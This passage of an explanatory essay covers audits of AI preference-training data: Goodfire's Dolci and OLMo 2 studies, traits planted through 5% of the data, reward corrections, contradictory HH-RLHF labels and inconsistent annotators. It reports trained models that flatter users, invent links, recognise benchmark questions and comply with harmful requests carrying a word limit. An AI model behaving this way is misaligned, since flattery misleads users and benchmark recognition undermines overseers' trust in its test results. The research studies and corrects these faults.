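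Preference training barely changed the model's scores on general sycophancy tests, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which it had previously answered neutrally. In another group of preference pairs, the preferred responses were stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish, and the rejected responses were polite refusals to write them, a pattern that researchers would be unlikely to test for. The model also got better at recognising which standard test a question came from, which makes its later test results less trustworthy.

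### Planted traits and partial fixes

The researchers tried four ways of changing what the model would learn:

- They left out the responsible pairs, or particular words in them.
- They subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward.
- They pushed the model's internal numbers towards the concept during training, so that the model had less need to learn it.
- They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and removed it afterwards, so that the model would connect the behaviour with the instruction.

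The correction to the reward is the easiest to write down:

new reward = reward − λ × concept score

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering response gets a reward 1 point higher than a blunt one only because it flatters, and its flattery score is 2 points higher. A λ of 0.5 cancels the advantage, and a larger λ makes the model avoid flattery even though the data favour it.

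Bhalla and colleagues tested the corrections on faults they had planted in the data themselves. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They also created preference pairs, again for 5% of the prompts, in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one did not. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. The corrections greatly reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness. This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what they had planted and had built a detector for it from separate examples.

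The corrections were less reliable for faults that nobody had planted. Changing the reward restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently and kept much of the improvement in general ability. But when the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, others often declined too. They also tried to correct four narrow behaviours: the invented links, the physics flattery, the questionable fan fiction and the recognition of tests. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more links than before preference training.

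The fan fiction shows why preference data alone may not be enough. The researchers removed the pairs they could find, and the model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found many more similar stories among the example answers from the earlier stage of training. An auditor with only the preference data could have removed the right pairs and wrongly expected the problem to disappear.

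Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for AI developers, so the company gains if developers believe their data contain hidden faults that it can find. In its post, Goodfire gives the 0.9 figure but not the 0.58. However, Goodfire also admits that the corrections for links and physics flattery fell short, and other researchers can check the results because Dolci and the Olmo models are public.

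### The earlier study of OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri had already traced a similar fault in an older model, OLMo 2 7B, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). After preference training, the model became more likely to grant a harmful request if the user added an instruction about format. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user asked for no more than 50 words, but it refused without the word limit. Before preference training, it had usually refused both versions.

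To find the pairs responsible, the researchers took a harmful answer from after training and a refusal from before it, and calculated the difference between the model's internal representations of the two. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. If a pair's difference pointed in a similar direction to the first one, that pair had probably pushed the model towards the harmful behaviour. The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs by this similarity, changed the data and trained the model again.

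| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None on tests of mathematics, following instructions and needless refusals |
| Keep those pairs but swap "chosen" and "rejected" | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Leave out responses from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | None in mathematics |

The 84% reduction is especially relevant to disclosure because leaving out the worst sources required a record of which AI model wrote each response in the dataset. A developer could publish that record with almost no effort. But the larger reduction is not surprising if the 20 models contributed about equally, because leaving out four would then affect far more than 30,000 pairs.

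Goodfire suggests that many of the highest-ranked pairs have the wrong label, because the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Whether a label is wrong depends on which requests one thinks a model should refuse. Several of the top five pairs involve explicit sexual content, but in one the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider legitimate. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the chosen response refuses to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Swapping labels by this ranking would reduce harmful answers but might also make the model worse at satire.

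### What human feedback rewards

AI models wrote or judged most of the pairs in the Goodfire studies. In the broadest audit of human judgments, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues examined seven datasets, leaving out questions with one correct answer. For each pair, they converted both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and took the difference. An autoencoder reduced the differences in each dataset to 32 features, and an AI model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

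The table shows some of the largest effects in four of the datasets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early set | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Help with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| LMArena, votes from a public site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusals (−31) |
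| PRISM, ratings of 21 language models | Substantive information about abortion (+11) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected for Meta | Practical steps instead of advice about attitude (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

HH-RLHF annotators preferred the model to deflect unethical requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favour of offensive content. Developers often combine public datasets, and one that combines these two trains its model on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues corrected the labels on the harmful LMArena examples, the safety score on a standard test of reward models rose by 37%, with no loss in the overall score.

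The researchers acknowledge that these effects are correlations. People may have rejected advice about eco-friendly hotels because they had asked for cheap ones, not because they dislike sustainability. The features also miss some of what people respond to, since a reward model, which doesn't show why a response was preferred, predicted the choices better. Still, when annotators had explained their choice in writing, at least one of the active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random features.

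A specification would never reveal a finding like the one about sustainability. If a developer trained on this dataset without checking it, the resulting model might mention the environment less often, even though nobody had decided that it should.

### Contradictions and inconsistent annotators

Published data also contain many doubtful labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for contradictions in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. They used a language model to estimate how likely the annotator's choice was, before and after showing it a similar pair with its label. If the similar pairs made the choice look much less likely, the annotators had probably applied different standards. The researchers also flagged choices that the model rated very unlikely from the start.

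Independent researchers flagged 8,500 pairs and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the comparisons, which yielded 3,873 flawed records. In some of these, the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Anthropic had asked annotators to pick the more harmful response in some sessions, so a few may have forgotten which response they were supposed to pick, but the records alone don't show whether this happened.

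Gemini also flagged 14.9% of a random sample, which would amount to about 24,000 pairs in the whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF at 39%. The gap suggests that researchers disagree on what counts as an error. AI judges also disagree: in the HH-RLHF test set, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but models from Meta and Anthropic both agreed with it on only 38 of them.

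Training on the corrected labels raised a model's agreement with the test labels only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%. Song and colleagues trained only one model from scratch on each version of the data. A dataset can apparently contain thousands of bad labels without much harming the model's average performance, so an auditor who reports many errors should also show that they matter.

Some annotators contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings between user and model at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding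 a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in other words.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing inconsistent annotators makes the verdicts stricter. The stricter verdicts are not necessarily right, because part of the difference may come from people who rate nearly everything close to 100 and so have little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% comes from ratings of prompts rather than comparisons of responses, and the researchers did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better model. They found no demographic or political trait that reliably predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

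Most public preference datasets cannot support this kind of check because they rarely contain two answers from the same person to the same question. Others have no code to identify each annotator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress at work may change what annotators prefer. If a vendor's whole workforce is under the same strain, collecting more judgments from it would not average out the effect. They have no results yet, and testing the idea fully would require records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which developers and vendors do not normally publish.

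### Behaviours that came back

The strongest evidence against the idea that behaviour can be traced to data comes from a 2026 experiment by Rosser and Lee. They studied the training stage in which Olmo 3 learns to imitate example answers, and chose seven habits that seemed to arise there. These included using bold type, presenting both sides, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked about 25,000 examples by likely influence, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

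For most habits, removing the examples most closely connected with the habit worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told someone that their feelings were valid, yet removing the 10% most closely connected with this habit did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. When the researchers trained the model on programming problems alone, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Refusal was the clear exception, because removing the right examples weakened it and adding them back restored it.

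The ranking methods seem to work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model trained on them behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge identified 97% of the bad examples, and removing those it flagged eliminated the bad behaviour. The researchers think that Olmo had already acquired most of the seven habits from earlier training, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data would bring them out.

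The experiment used example answers instead of preference pairs, only 1% of the full dataset, and a form of training that adjusts a small part of the model, so it may understate what removing data can do. But its results fit Goodfire's quite well. In both, researchers could trace and change refusals, while habits that overlap with much of the model's other behaviour were hard to remove. This matters for disclosure because a model's political lean is one of the things the public would most like to trace. Bhatia and colleagues did change political stances with preference pairs built for the purpose, so preference data can carry such values even if ordinary preference data rarely show a clear source for them.

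Another group of researchers measured how Olmo 3 7B ranked 265 values at each stage of training, using almost 44,000 questions that implicitly required a choice between two values. The ranking changed most when the model learned to imitate ordinary example answers and when it trained on preference pairs. It changed much less in the final stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Olmo became more cautious during the imitation stage and less cautious during preference training, which supports Goodfire's finding on refusals.

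The same researchers tried to predict the changes from the data and did better than chance, although they considered the results somewhat inconclusive. Their predictions from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from all of it. This supports publishing a random sample, at least for showing broad tendencies. But a 1% sample of Dolci would contain only two or three pairs from a group that makes up 0.1% of the dataset.

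They also found a dataset that would mislead a reader who had no access to the starting model. When they trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it became less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen responses were still less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself.

### What the audits needed besides the data

| Finding | What the researchers needed besides the records | What tests of the finished model would probably have shown |
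|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals after training on Dolci | A model from before preference training, and computing power to train it | The weakness, but not its cause |
| Flattery on physics questions | The same | Little, since general sycophancy tests barely changed |
| Harmful answers to requests with a word limit | OLMo 2 from before and after preference training, and computing power to retrain it | The weakness, if a tester happened to try that combination |
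| LMArena users' dislike of refusals | Software for comparing texts, and an AI model to describe the features | Nothing about the users |
| Contradictory labels in HH-RLHF | An open model and an AI judge | Nothing about particular labels |
| Annotators who contradict themselves | A code for each annotator, and repeated questions | Nothing about the annotators |

Researchers can answer many questions about the people who made the judgments from the records alone, if the records include the right fields, but they need much more to show that the data changed a model. Leon Bergen, one of the Dolci researchers, told Ai2 that his team did not have to guess which part of Olmo's training caused an effect, because it could change one part and compare the result with the official model from that stage. Ai2 has its own reason to publicise this, since openness distinguishes its models from those of larger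 developers.

Outside researchers can sometimes study the effects of preference data without the developer's model. Bhalla and colleagues did much of their work on Llama, which Ai2 did not build, and refusals fell in it as well as in Olmo. If a company published its preference data but not its model, a researcher could train an open model on the data and see what changed. This would show how the data tend to change models, but not how they changed the company's product, because the same records can affect different model families differently.

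Searching the data costs little. Ranking all of OLMo 2's pairs took about $30 of computing time, compared with $320 and $500 for two other methods. Song and colleagues needed less than ten hours of graphics-processor time in total to score HH-RLHF. Retraining costs more, and Rosser and Lee used a small sample because they could not afford the full training, which makes their results harder to interpret. A disclosure law might help independent researchers more if it came with public funds for computing.

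Testing the finished model would have caught the most dangerous of these faults, the drop in refusals. Standard tests showed it, and a developer could have responded by adding more safety training without finding the preference pairs that caused it. The data were most useful for faults that nobody had thought to test for, such as the physics flattery. Once researchers know about such a fault, they can write a test for it and run that test on models whose data are secret.

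### From open models to secret ones

These results may not hold for the largest developers' data. Dolci pairs responses from different AI models, so some of its faults may be accidents of the pairing, such as when a large model complied and a small one refused. Data from a developer that collects human judgments on its own model's responses would have different accidental faults. Large companies also combine preference data with other reward signals, train specifically for safety, and employ people to look for such problems. The Goodfire experiments used models with up to 70 billion parameters, and much larger models may learn differently.

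The GPT-4o update is some evidence that similar faults occur in unpublished data, but one incident cannot show how common they are. The audits of open data cannot show this either, because researchers chose a few well-known datasets instead of randomly sampling all the data developers use.

The open datasets also differ from the drug trials that became scandals. The published article on Study 329 misrepresented results in the company's own report. Ai2 had published every pair in Dolci, and the researchers found side effects but no deception. AI developers may still have something to hide, since a company with embarrassing preference data would be unlikely to publish it voluntarily. So far, the main evidence for opening the data is that outsiders notice things the developers missed.

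Nobody outside the leading companies has yet been able to test the accountability argument on those companies' current models, because the preference data are secret. Goodfire is one of the four organisations that OpenAI has admitted as embedded assessors. If the agreed scope of its work included preference data, Goodfire could apply the Dolci method to them and report whether they reward the behaviour set out in the Model Spec. Readers would have to trust that report, because they could not see the data themselves.
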